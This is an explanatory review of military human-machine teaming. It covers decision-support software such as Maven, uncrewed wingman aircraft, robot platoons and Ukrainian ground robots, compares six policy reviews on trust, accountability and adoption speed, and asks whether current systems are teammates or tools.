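# Military human-machine teams: the issues that policy reviews identify in developing and deploying them

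## What is a human-machine team, and why do armed forces want one?

A human-machine team, in military usage, is a group of one or more people and one or more partly autonomous machines that work interdependently toward a common goal. The machine may be an aircraft, a ground vehicle, a vessel or software alone. By 2023, Australia, China, India, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States each had at least one programme to build autonomous aircraft that would fly beside crewed fighters, according to *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023), a report by Nurkin and Siegel for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

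In the simplest case, software helps an intelligence analyst who has more drone video than anyone could watch. The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 to ease that problem. Its software detects, tags and traces objects or people of interest in video and other intelligence, and analysts decide which results deserve a closer look. The company Palantir develops the current version, the Maven Smart System, for the US government. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Officers also use it to draw up and rank lists of targets. Such software is called a decision-support system because it gives a person analysis or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person.

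A fighter pilot may soon fly with an uncrewed wingman, an autonomous aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter. The US Air Force calls its version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In the usual concept, one pilot assigns tasks to a handful of relatively cheap aircraft, which fly ahead to scout, jam, strike, or draw fire so that enemy air defences give away their positions. On the Fury, a wingman built by Anduril, software handles navigation, obstacle avoidance and the flight profile, while an operator sets tasks, watches and steps in when necessary, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu*, a Czech news report. Báo Mới's *Phi công F-22 lần đầu điều khiển tiêm kích không người lái*, a Vietnamese report, describes an October 2026 test in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent a Fury tactical instructions and a mission plan over a secure data link. The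 drone's software interpreted them and flew a simulated combat mission.

On the ground, the US Army has tried out an infantry platoon with robots. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes the Army's first such platoon, which an experimental company at Fort Moore, Georgia, began to set up in September 2023. It has 18 infantry soldiers. Four form the headquarters, five run aerial drones, some of them armed, and nine run the ground robots: three small vehicles, usually with machine guns, and two four-legged scouts. In an attack, the robots go ahead of the riflemen so that the enemy's first shots hit robots instead of soldiers. Army leaders describe this aim as "No blood for first contact." In exercises, the riflemen often spoiled the plan by opening fire before the robots had met the enemy.

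### A loose label and some firmer terms

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) described human-machine teams as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. All three pairings fit that description, and so would much ordinary modern weaponry. In *What, Why and When?* (2024), a review from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto prefer a stricter definition, under which people and machines also share their intentions and an understanding of the task, and change roles as they work. Whether any current system meets that standard is disputed.

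Much of the argument is about autonomy, a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human instruction. Machines have it to different degrees. The platoon's four-legged robots have almost none, since a soldier steers them remotely. Its small reconnaissance drones can follow a series of waypoints. The Fury can fly a whole mission once an operator has set the task.

Human supervision also varies. A person is "in the loop" when the machine needs their approval for each action, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. For example, an officer who must approve every strike on a list compiled by software is in the loop, while an air-defence operator who watches a system engage incoming missiles and can stop it is on the loop. The same equipment can often work either way, so the terms describe how a person supervises a machine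 rather than a type of machine.

Trust means a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its task. Operators leave a useful machine idle if they trust it too little and follow it into error if they trust it too much. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will be safe, lawful and effective in its intended use. Not all governments use "assurance" this way. In a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, the White House used the term to mean ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and complies with law and policy, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. That wording lists the qualities the government wants but doesn't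 specify what would count as proof that a system has them.

### The military case for teaming

Rickli and colleagues start from the losses in Ukraine. When they wrote, Ukraine was reportedly losing more than 10,000 drones a month, and Russia had lost more than 2,000 tanks since its invasion began. Armed forces would struggle to buy many more tanks, fighters and advanced artillery pieces, so they feel pressure to supplement them with large numbers of cheap machines that a commander can accept losing. US planners also wanted to offset China's rapid military development with thousands of small autonomous weapons. Massed expendable aircraft can saturate an enemy's air defences and make the enemy use up its missiles. But Nurkin and Siegel warn that even expendable systems and their payloads can be worth several million dollars, and that a force must be able to replace them as fast as it loses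 them.

A force with many machines needs a human-machine team only when it runs short of people to operate them. The UK Ministry of Defence cites 2016 trials by its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company QinetiQ, in which operators could manage four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying a single drone through complex terrain while avoiding threats took an operator's full attention, so the other machines went unattended. The ministry also points to trials in which operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones, as long as the swarm appeared to them as a single unit. How many machines one person can handle therefore depends largely on how much the machines do for themselves. The first gain that armed forces expect from autonomy is relief for overloaded operators.

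Armed forces also expect human-machine teams to help with communications. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. A machine that does more of the work on board needs less bandwidth and is more likely to survive and keep working if it loses contact.

Another reason is speed. Sensors gather more data than staffs can read in time, and software that sorts the data may let a commander act before the opponent does. Armed forces also want to protect their own soldiers. The British ministry wanted to lighten troops' burdens and protect them better, and the American platoon exists to put robots where soldiers would otherwise be the first casualties.

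Rickli and colleagues call these "perceived advantages", and the caution is fair because the sources they cite for most of them are think-tank papers and commentary. In the British note, the operator trials come closest to a measurement. Evidence that a person can supervise more machines when the machines need less attention does not show that the resulting force fights better.

Armed forces keep people in the team partly because AI remains brittle, although the expected gains alone would argue for removing people wherever possible. AI can fail suddenly and in ways its users did not foresee, and an enemy can deliberately deceive it. The British ministry warned in 2018 that AI tends to fail catastrophically at the edge of its abilities rather than gradually. It also judged machines poor at reading context, giving the example of an assault in a built-up area, where a soldier has to tell a combatant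 from a child who has picked up a gun. Rickli and colleagues observe that commanders have little incentive to field weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict.

These assessments are dated, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2018 and even since early 2024. The ministry confined its note to narrow AI, systems that each do a limited range of tasks, and said its assumptions would no longer hold if a machine could do everything a human brain can. Rickli and colleagues also caution that the brittleness of current systems may not carry over to future ones. Newer systems do still fail, sometimes for mundane reasons. In April 2026 a prototype of General Atomics' Vengeance wingman crashed because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, Centrum.cz reports. This was a simpler error than the subtle failures of judgement that worry the reviewers, and test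 flights resumed in May.

There is also an ethical reason to keep people in the team, and it would remain even if machines were entirely dependable. Many people and governments do not accept that a machine should kill without human involvement. Diplomats have argued for years over "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real influence over the use of force, but they have not agreed on a definition.

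A more hopeful argument for pairing people with machines is that each makes up for what the other lacks. The ministry illustrated this with a 2005 chess competition open to any mix of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters with strong machines because they were skilled at directing the computers' analysis. However, chess has fixed rules and both players can see every piece, so the example is weak evidence for a claim about war.

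The reasons for using autonomy also conflict with the reasons for keeping people involved. Autonomy is most useful when the radio link is down or events move too fast for people to react, which is also when a supervisor can do least. The British approach is to vary the degree of human control from moment to moment. Operators leave low-risk tasks to the machines, concentrate on ambiguous ones, and rely on automated alerts to call them back in time to understand the situation and act. Alerts from a machine out of radio contact cannot reach an operator, so someone must decide beforehand what the machine may do alone.

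### What armed forces were using by late 2026

Decision-support software has spread furthest. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Defence officials cited by Terrill say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within the first 96 hours. Neither figure measures how closely anyone checked each target or how many of the targets were mistakes.

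Ground robots have become routine in Ukraine. The country's defence ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Small attack drones have made the zone near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots now carry supplies in and casualties out. Almost every brigade has a ground robot unit. Units earn points toward equipment for each successful mission, which gives them a reason to overcount, but overcounting alone probably doesn't explain a fourfold rise. Russia uses ground robots too. Ukrainian drone units struck more than 3,000 of them between January and mid-September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026).

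Much of this involves little autonomy. The vast majority of Ukrainian missions are simple supply runs, and TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work* describes soldiers under cover operating a wire-laying robot by remote control. Both uses keep people out of danger. The American robot platoon, intended for closer cooperation between soldiers and machines in an attack, was still an experiment in January 2025, when the Army planned to issue prototype equipment to two regular units.

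Uncrewed wingmen are moving from prototype to production. The US Air Force awarded its first production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026 (Scanlon, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). By early October it had handed the first aircraft to an experimental unit at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (El Español, *EEUU recibe los primeros drones de combate colaborativos*, 2026). Both types have now fired a live missile, the Fury in July and the Vengeance, at a digital target, in November (Indian Defense News, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History*, 2026).

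Work with crewed aircraft is at an earlier stage. In September a Vengeance flew in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E to prepare for control from crewed aircraft (D'Urso, 2026, *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II and F-15E Strike Eagle*). Anduril's Fury had likewise flown beside F-35s without taking orders from their pilots, so the F-22 trial in October was a real step. In December the Air Force sent two aircraft of each type to Emerald Flag in Florida, their first large exercise with crewed fighters (UA.News, *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*). The Air Force wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032.

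## Which reviews exist, and what issues do they name?

Six reviews from Switzerland, Britain and the United States, published between 2021 and early 2024, set out most of the issues. They name many of the same difficulties but disagree about whether it would be worse to adopt human-machine teams too slowly or to field them before anyone understands how they behave in war. The literature also includes a 2024 UK Ministry of Defence concept note on human-machine decision-making and a 2025 report that the research organisation RAND wrote for the US Army.

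### The Geneva review

Rickli and colleagues wrote their review for armasuisse Science and Technology, the technology centre of the Swiss defence ministry. Quentin Ladetto, who directs armasuisse's foresight programme, commissioned the study and is one of its three named authors, although an inside page credits the research to Rickli and Mantellassi. Ladetto writes in his preface that the phrase "human-machine teaming" was already influencing research programmes and budgets, and he wanted to check what people meant by it. The review draws on academic and defence literature and an interview with one specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

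Much of the first half therefore deals with definitions. The second half, on military difficulties, opens with the conditions of war: stress, lack of time, jammed communications and operators with too much to take in. Three sections follow, on why teaming is likely to spread faster in the air than on land or at sea, on interoperability (the ability of different services and allied forces to operate together), and on training. The authors chose these topics because they found them mostly missing from earlier writing on military teams, so the sections reflect gaps in the literature rather than a ranking of dangers.

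That choice explains why some issues appear in unexpected places. Rickli and colleagues consider trust central, yet they discuss it mainly under the definition of a team. They raise testing among their seven recommendations, where they ask for trials that reproduce wartime stress, time pressure and overload. Accountability has no section. Their footnotes cite two legal articles, one on blame and liability in human-machine teams and one on commanders' responsibility for autonomous weapons, but only for points about terminology.

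Two of the recommendations concern longer-term developments. One is that armed forces monitor progress toward artificial general intelligence, which could in theory give a machine many of the abilities of a real teammate. The other is that they monitor neurotechnology, since a direct link between brain and machine might save an overloaded operator from having to use a screen or tablet.

### Five more reviews, written for different purposes

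In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Trusted Partners*, a brief solely about trust, with Margarita Konaev as lead author. The brief summarises competing views of what trust is, examines attempts to build trustworthy AI, and looks for gaps in US military research. According to the brief, defence researchers had concentrated on technical features meant to earn trust, such as explainability, and had paid less attention to the people who were expected to trust the systems.

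The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is a research agenda written mainly for the US Air Force. People must direct and oversee military AI, but decades of research have found that they often do this badly, because their attention lapses and poorly designed systems leave them disengaged. The National Academies therefore ask what a machine must show people about how it works, how people and machines should hand tasks to each other, and how to train the two as a unit. They also want research on bias, on enemies who tamper with the information an AI system relies on, and on testing software whose behaviour changes over time.

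*Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) surveys the policy problems that Britain and its allies face with military systems that have any autonomous capability. Human-machine teaming is one of several topics it covers. The review belongs to a series edited at King's College London, and the series is part of a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. A British public research council funded the work. Krause calls it "exploratory and cursory" and relies mostly on government papers, think-tank reports and other sources outside academic journals.

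Because of that breadth, Krause lists the most social and legal issues. The list begins with five dangers: biased data that shape who becomes a target, harm to civilians that escapes scrutiny, blurred responsibility, escalation, and weaker deterrence. The legal questions include whether a state or an individual is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. Krause also covers public opinion, citing a poll published in February 2021 in which 56.3 per cent of people in Britain opposed lethal autonomous weapons. The poll was about weapons that might act without human control, so it is poor evidence of what people think of a soldier working with a supply robot.

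Nurkin and Siegel held workshops and interviews between November 2022 and June 2023. Their report for the Atlantic Council names 20 of the people they consulted, including serving officers, military psychologists, academics and an executive of Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer that paid for the work. They define teaming broadly, including software with no physical form. Most of the obstacles they describe are obstacles to adoption: a cautious bureaucracy, slow purchasing, weak trust and training, unsettled ethical questions, possible reactions by opponents, and public misgivings about military AI.

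*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) came from a collaboration between the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit that promotes US competitiveness in AI and other technologies. It drew on three workshops, each held simultaneously in London and Washington. In November 2022 the participants listed existing capabilities and forecast what armed forces could field by 2030. In December they refined the list and considered what adopting those capabilities would require, and in February 2023 they discussed principles for implementation. The two organisations also worked separately with the UK Ministry of Defence and a US Marine Corps laboratory.

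Kaushal and colleagues use "human-machine collaboration" for thinking tasks such as planning, and "human-machine teaming" for action in physical space. They look mainly at consequences for warfare. A commander who expects to lose machines instead of soldiers may attempt riskier manoeuvres. Software may let small headquarters do work that once needed a large staff, or it may help senior commanders control distant units directly. Kaushal and colleagues believe China's armed forces intend to use it for direct control.

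These six works are not fully independent. Konaev was among the experts whom Nurkin and Siegel consulted, and Kaushal and colleagues cite two of her other publications. Rickli and colleagues cite the Atlantic Council report, the CSET brief and the National Academies. When several reviews name the same issue, the agreement may partly reflect shared reading and experts.

### Where three broad surveys overlap

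The reviews by Rickli and colleagues, by Krause, and by Nurkin and Siegel each cover the whole field, so they can be compared issue by issue. Here, "at length" means a headed section or at least two paragraphs, and "briefly" means anything less.

| Issue | Rickli and colleagues | Krause | Nurkin and Siegel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "team" | At length | Briefly | At length |
| Trust | At length, mainly under the definition of a team | At length | At length |
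| Whether teams outperform people or machines alone | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly |
| How combat strains the team | At length | Briefly | Briefly |
| Differences between land, sea and air | At length | Omitted | Omitted; sea and air examples without a comparison |
| Accountability for harm | Omitted | At length | Omitted; they ask who decides, not who answers |
| Ethics and law | Briefly | At length | At length |
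| Testing and assurance | Briefly, in a recommendation | At length | At length, mostly as experimentation |
| Training | At length | At length | At length |
| Cooperation between services and with allies | At length | Briefly | At length on US services, briefly on allies |
| Escalation between states | Omitted | At length | At length |
| Public attitudes | Briefly | At length | At length |
| Procurement and industry | Briefly | At length | At length |

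Trust and training are the only issues that all three surveys cover in full. The row on performance matters more, because the case for teaming depends on it. All three surveys include the expectation that people and machines will complement each other, but none has a section on whether they do. Nurkin and Siegel come closest to addressing this when they write that intelligence tasks that once took days now take hours, but they cite no measurement.

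The gap on accountability partly reflects the writers' different aims. Rickli and colleagues were looking for neglected topics, and lawyers and campaigners had already written a good deal about responsibility for autonomous weapons. Nurkin and Siegel ask which member of a team should decide and when a machine's judgement might override a commander's, which are questions that come before an accident. Krause is more helpful on who must explain the outcome afterwards.

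Whether a review covers escalation depends largely on its subject. Rickli and colleagues study the relationship within the team and do not discuss escalation. Krause writes about autonomous weapons in general and worries that two sides' machines could react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. Nurkin and Siegel imagine an uncrewed US craft patrolling a contested border. If the other side destroyed it, nobody would die, which might keep a crisis small. But the other side might then shoot down more of them, and the United States would have to decide how many losses to tolerate before responding.

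They also expect opponents to target the human controllers, who may be far behind the front. Kaushal and colleagues predict the same and cite a precedent from 1991, when an Iraqi missile hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia. On this view, machines may shift the danger to other people and places instead of removing it.

### Too slow or too soon?

Nurkin and Siegel regard delay as the main danger. They argue that the Pentagon may lose its military edge to China if it adopts teaming slowly. They blame slow adoption on a "frozen middle" of fairly senior officers and civilians whose habits and incentives favour caution. As an example, they cite a Pentagon official who said that one service had "lawyered up against the other" when the Army wanted an electronic warfare algorithm developed by the US Navy. The laboratory that owned the algorithm took nine months to approve the transfer, and after eighteen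 months officials concluded that the agreement between the two services' laboratories was inadequate.

They recommend quicker purchasing, rewards for officers who take risks, and fuller use of powers that commanders already hold. They want others to copy Task Force 59, which the US 5th Fleet set up in September 2021 to experiment with uncrewed vessels and AI in the Middle East. Its software learns what normal activity looks like and flags anomalies for people to investigate. The fleet's commander said that each small vessel could extend the surveillance network by 30 kilometres. Army and Air Force units in the region later set up their own task forces, but nobody had yet worked out how to spread the results across the whole department.

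The algorithm story is good evidence that the Pentagon can be slow, but it doesn't establish the larger claim that the delay made the United States lose any advantage over China.

Kaushal and colleagues also want American and British forces to move quickly, with selected capabilities in service before 2030. But they expect no lasting Western lead in AI, because China's research base is comparable. If both sides have similar machines, the advantage goes to the force that combines them better with its people. They think Western forces could do this well because these forces trust junior leaders to adapt, but buying equipment sooner would not by itself make them better at it.

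Rickli and colleagues fear that armed forces are planning for better conditions than they will face in war. In their view, planners cannot assume secure communications, superior data or a passive enemy. They don't oppose adopting human-machine teams, and they warn that a country that falls far behind its allies or gets too far ahead of them will struggle to fight beside them.

The National Academies set a stricter condition, calling their research priorities "fundamental prerequisites to the safe introduction of AI systems" into critical situations. Some of those priorities have a horizon of 11 to 15 years from 2022, or roughly the mid-2030s. Read literally, the condition would have kept AI out of complex operations for more than a decade, but the academies expected the armed forces to start sooner with limited applications.

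Krause argues that a rushed introduction may delay adoption, because soldiers come to trust a system slowly and can lose that trust after one serious failure. The review cites a 2016 warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that trust could erode until commanders used autonomous systems only for missions they could not perform any other way. Krause therefore cautions against policies that aim for quick results. The argument is plausible, but the review gives no example of a military system whose adoption was delayed this way.

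The competitive argument persuades some people outside government. Krause cites American polling, published in 2016, in which opposition to developing lethal autonomous weapons fell by nearly 20 percentage points when respondents considered that adversaries might develop them too. This helps explain why rivalry with China is so prominent in the case for speed, though it is not evidence that the weapons would work.

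Nurkin and Siegel, who advocate speed, also consider risk. They want people to receive as much preparation as the machines, and they warn that untrained staff might act on information a language model has made up. But they present trust, ethics and training largely as ways to advance adoption. When they recommend studying the long-term risks, their first reason is to pre-empt the argument that the Pentagon has not thought them through. Rickli and colleagues want to study failure for a different reason, to find out whether a team can do a given job at all.

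### How sponsor and purpose bear on the split

The split between the reviews follows sponsorship fairly closely. Lockheed Martin, which sells combat aircraft, paid for the report that argues most strongly for faster adoption. According to his biography in that report, Nurkin is a partner in a firm that advises newer suppliers trying to enter the defence market, and the reforms he and Siegel recommend would help such suppliers. Established manufacturers might not welcome all of these reforms, which favour cheap uncrewed systems and commercial software over large aircraft programmes. The Special Competitive Studies Project exists to strengthen American competitiveness, so it was likely to see teaming as part of a contest with China.

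The cautious reviewers had incentives as well. The National Academies were writing about research needs, and researchers benefit when a report concludes that more research must come first. Krause worked in a programme on trustworthy systems and concluded that trust was the central problem. Ladetto had doubts about the word "team" before the Geneva study began, and Rickli and colleagues concluded that armed forces misuse it.

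None of this proves that a sponsor dictated a conclusion, and the question each group set itself probably explains more about its conclusions than its sponsor does. Nurkin and Siegel's report has "Accelerating Adoption" in its subtitle, and the workshops behind Kaushal and colleagues started from what forces could field by 2030. Neither project was designed to ask whether fielding was wise. Rickli and colleagues asked whether teaming was realistic at all, which made a sceptical answer possible. CSET is harder to place, because it calls teaming key to realising the promise of military AI but also holds that better engineering will not be enough to produce well-judged trust.

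The complaint that the Pentagon adopts such technology slowly was reasonable in 2023. It is much less convincing for decision-support software now that the Maven Smart System is in wide use, and uncrewed wingmen have also reached production. The armed forces did not wait for the research that the National Academies called a prerequisite. Wide use does not show that the National Academies' caution was mistaken, because the number of users is weak evidence of how well they supervise the software.

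Both camps recommend realistic trials, but for different purposes, and this is their clearest practical difference. Nurkin and Siegel want people to try to break the technology so that they learn its limits, come to trust it and adopt it sooner. Rickli and colleagues want trials to inform a decision about each task, based on the chance of failure, the cost of a backup and the unit's ability to carry on without the machine. Under that approach, a successful trial could still lead to a decision not to field the team.

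## Are today's systems teammates or tools?

No publicly described military system meets the standard for a teammate that Rickli and colleagues set in February 2024. Systems have come closer to it since then, mainly because language models can now discuss a task with the people doing it. But some researchers reject the standard and see no reason to judge machines by their resemblance to human colleagues.

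### What a team requires

Rickli and colleagues argue that people often misuse the word "team" for machines, and that it loses its meaning if it covers every use of a machine. The word comes from the study of human groups, and they quote a 1992 definition by Salas and others in which a team is two or more people, each with a specific role, who depend on each other and adapt to each other in pursuit of a goal they value. Applying the word to machines, they reason, implies that the members need each other's work, shift tasks between them, communicate in both directions and share a mental model, a common understanding of the task and of what each will do next. Most of the machines that armed forces, think tanks and academics call teammates lack several of these features.

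For a full definition, they turned to *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023), by Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, work psychologists at two German universities. The psychologists mapped recent research on human-AI teaming and read the most closely connected papers. They found that writers used "partner" and "teammate" as buzzwords and rarely defined them. The one elaborate definition they found focused on what the machine must be able to do, so they wrote their own about the team as a whole.

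Berretta and colleagues describe teaming as a process in which people and at least partly autonomous AI systems contribute complementary abilities and depend on each other in reaching a common goal. Their roles change as the work proceeds. The definition sets no pass mark, but its parts can be turned into questions about a real system:

- Autonomy: does the machine choose any of its own actions?
- Interdependence: does each member need the other's work to do its own?
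- Changing roles: can a task pass from one to the other when circumstances change?
- Two-way communication: can the machine ask, warn and propose, as well as take orders and deliver results?
- Shared awareness and intentions: does each have the relevant facts about the situation and about what the other is trying to do?
- Shared mental models: can each predict what the other will do in a situation they have not rehearsed?

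The definition also requires trust, which depends on the person as well as the machine.

Rickli and colleagues use a scene from recent wars to show how much looser military usage is. An operator flies a drone whose image-recognition software identifies targets, and an artillery unit uses the information to destroy one of the targets. This fits the UK Ministry of Defence's description of a human-machine team as an effective integration of humans, robots and AI, because all three are present and work together well.

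It does much worse on the six questions. Suppose the software only draws a box around anything that looks like a military vehicle. It has very little autonomy, because the operator decides where the drone flies and what to do about each box. There is some interdependence, the only one of the six conditions that Rickli and colleagues do not list as missing, since the operator relies on the boxes and the software can only process what the operator films. Roles are fixed, so if the operator is overwhelmed, the software cannot take over the flying or call the artillery.

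The operator and the gunners are a team in the ordinary sense, and the software is a tool they use. Communication runs only from the software to the operator. The operator may know that a tank was abandoned yesterday or that friendly troops are close by, but cannot give this information to the software, which has only the image and cannot request more. With experience, the operator may also learn which objects the software confuses, but the software has no model of the operator.

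### A scale from tool to teammate

Few systems are as simple as that, so Rickli and colleagues place them on a continuum from tool through collaborator to teammate. Systems closer to the teammate end involve a more complex human-machine relationship and need more mature technology. A remotely piloted surveillance drone is at the tool end. They put Project Maven between tool and collaborator because its software could find and flag objects but could not take over other work from the analysts or hand work back. The uncrewed wingman is further along because it is expected to have more autonomy and two-way communication with a pilot. They reserve the teammate end for future systems.

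The continuum helps counter exaggerated claims, but it combines very different qualities in one scale. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, separate three of these qualities: a machine's autonomy, its interdependence with people, and how human it seems. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, draws social responses from people although it has almost no autonomy. A warehouse cart may choose its own goals and routes without anyone forming a relationship with it. It is hard to say which of these machines is closer to a teammate on a single scale.

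Another problem with placing whole programmes on the line from tool to teammate is that programmes change. By 2026 Maven included a language model that helped draw up target lists, so readers can learn little about it from its old position.

### Is a human team the right standard?

Dr S. Huber, the human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed, objected to judging machines by the requirements of human teams, because machines are inherently different from people. Huber also questioned whether team members need shared awareness of a situation, and suggested that it may be more useful to think of awareness as distributed, with each member holding the part it needs.

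An example in Lyons and colleagues supports this view. In a video game called *Team Space Fortress*, two players control spaceships and try to destroy a fortress. Software that had learned to play made its ship spin as it flew, for no reason a human partner could see. The spinning did not hinder cooperation, because the partner only needed to know roughly where the ship would be. Strange behaviour does less harm in a game, though, and soldiers beside an armed robot would need to predict much more of what it does.

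Rickli and colleagues answer that anyone who builds a team with machines must also deal with the social side of teamwork. This is a good defence of what the word "team" means, but it does not show that a machine with human social skills would do a military job better than one without them.

Other critics would drop the word because it makes machines sound like persons. In his preface, Ladetto raises the possibility of replacing it with "interaction" or "use". An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, reports the critics' concern that human-like descriptions lead operators to believe AI understands the world through intuition, memory and reason, as people do. Changing one word would not end the habit, since people have described AI in human terms from its beginnings, as Johnson (2023) notes in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*. The temptation has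 probably grown because "AI" has come to mean language models almost exclusively, as Carchidi (2025) observes in *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI*, and language models produce fluent conversation.

Lyons, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and colleagues study people's perception of machines as teammates. A pilot readily relies on an autopilot but would hesitate to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot does but has to count on the drone to help when needed. In one survey they describe, researchers asked workers about technologies the workers considered intelligent, and about a third called theirs a teammate. Such answers help predict how people will treat a machine, but they don't show what it can do.

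In their Atlantic Council report, Nurkin and Siegel urge the Pentagon to expand its definition of teaming to include AI agents and decision-support software. Rickli and colleagues agree that a teammate need not have a body, but the two groups disagree about how demanding the relationship must be. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose authors include US Army researchers, defines teaming as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. It associates teaming with low to medium machine autonomy and uses "human-autonomy teaming" for the more demanding kind. Two years after Berretta and colleagues called for a common definition, researchers were still using different ones.

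### Handlers instead of teammates

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes modelling the relationship instead on that between a soldier and a military dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind or be certain what it will do, but learns through long familiarity to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that people should approach opaque AI systems in the same way, as handlers rather than users.

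Wood considers two other comparisons worse. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which brings in the separate wrong of using children in war and greatly overstates how unpredictable the weapons are. Others speak of centaurs, half human and half horse. That image suggests that person and machine are fused, and so hides the machine's ability to carry out processes that nobody is directing at the time.

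Under this proposal, handlers would start working with a system during its training, where they would see the data and the system's mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to release it and would be accountable for that decision. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood objects that much of the debate about human-machine teaming assumes a machine that is already trained, and so overlooks what handlers could learn from the training.

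Wood also sets out where the comparison with dogs fails. A fault in networked software can spread to many machines at once, whereas a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. Software makes mistakes because of bad data, programming faults or enemy interference, rather than fear or excitement. It is also unclear how a machine could be sincere, as a dog can. Soldiers' attachment to machines is another problem. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a damaged robot in tears and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Soldiers who take such risks for a machine defeat the purpose of sending it. Wood suggests pairing the handler with software that can be loaded into whichever vehicle is available, so that the vehicle remains expendable.

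Wood's handler model suits a small unit with a few robots or wingmen better than it suits Maven. Most of Maven's users cannot attend the training of a language model at a private company. An update could also change the behaviour a handler had learned to expect. Wood wants handlers to view the system as a collaborator while knowing that it is not an agent, which may be hard under stress. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment.

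Still, the strict definition of a team has a weakness. Soldiers readily call a dog and its handler a team. The two depend on each other and communicate in both directions, although the dog does not understand the mission. If soldiers are using the word properly, the members of a team do not need similar minds.

### The 2024 verdict against the systems of 2026

Rickli and colleagues judged that real human-machine teams were "not yet a reality" and that the necessary technology did not exist. They relied partly on a source that was already old, a 2020 research agenda by Seeber and others, which held that a machine teammate would have to do more than the chatbots of that time. It would need to define problems, compare solutions, make plans, act on them, learn from earlier work and join in reviews afterwards.

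Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task and operate other software to complete it, can now do much of this on a computer. Rickli and colleagues also considered "frontier AI" essential, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. Armed forces now have such models, including the one in Maven.

Uncrewed wingmen have also advanced. In the F-22 trial of October 2026, the pilot directed a single Fury and left the manoeuvres to its software, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Earlier in the year, a Vengeance flew for more than four hours on mission-level commands from a person at a ground station, as Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative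 Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that wingmen had flown together and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. The definition of a human-machine team does not cover this kind of coordination among machines.

The table applies the six conditions to this public evidence.

| Condition | Uncrewed wingman | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Partly met: a person sets the task and software chooses the manoeuvres | Partly met: it can plan and complete a task with many steps |
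| Interdependence | Intended, but the F-22 trial only simulated combat | Partly met: staff use its output and it needs their data |
| Changing roles | Not shown | Possible on a computer, not shown in military use |
| Two-way communication | Orders to the aircraft shown; questions or proposals from it not shown | Met, in ordinary language |
| Shared awareness and intentions | Not shown beyond the assigned task | Limited to the information it receives |
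| Shared mental models | Not shown | Not shown |

The 2024 verdict is most out of date on communication. A staff officer can ask a language model why it ranked one target above another, correct a mistaken assumption and get a revised list. Good teammates also volunteer information. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated drone crews with software in place of one of their three members volunteered less information than all-human crews. The software long predates current language models, so the result may not apply to them, but the same measurement would be a fair test of them.

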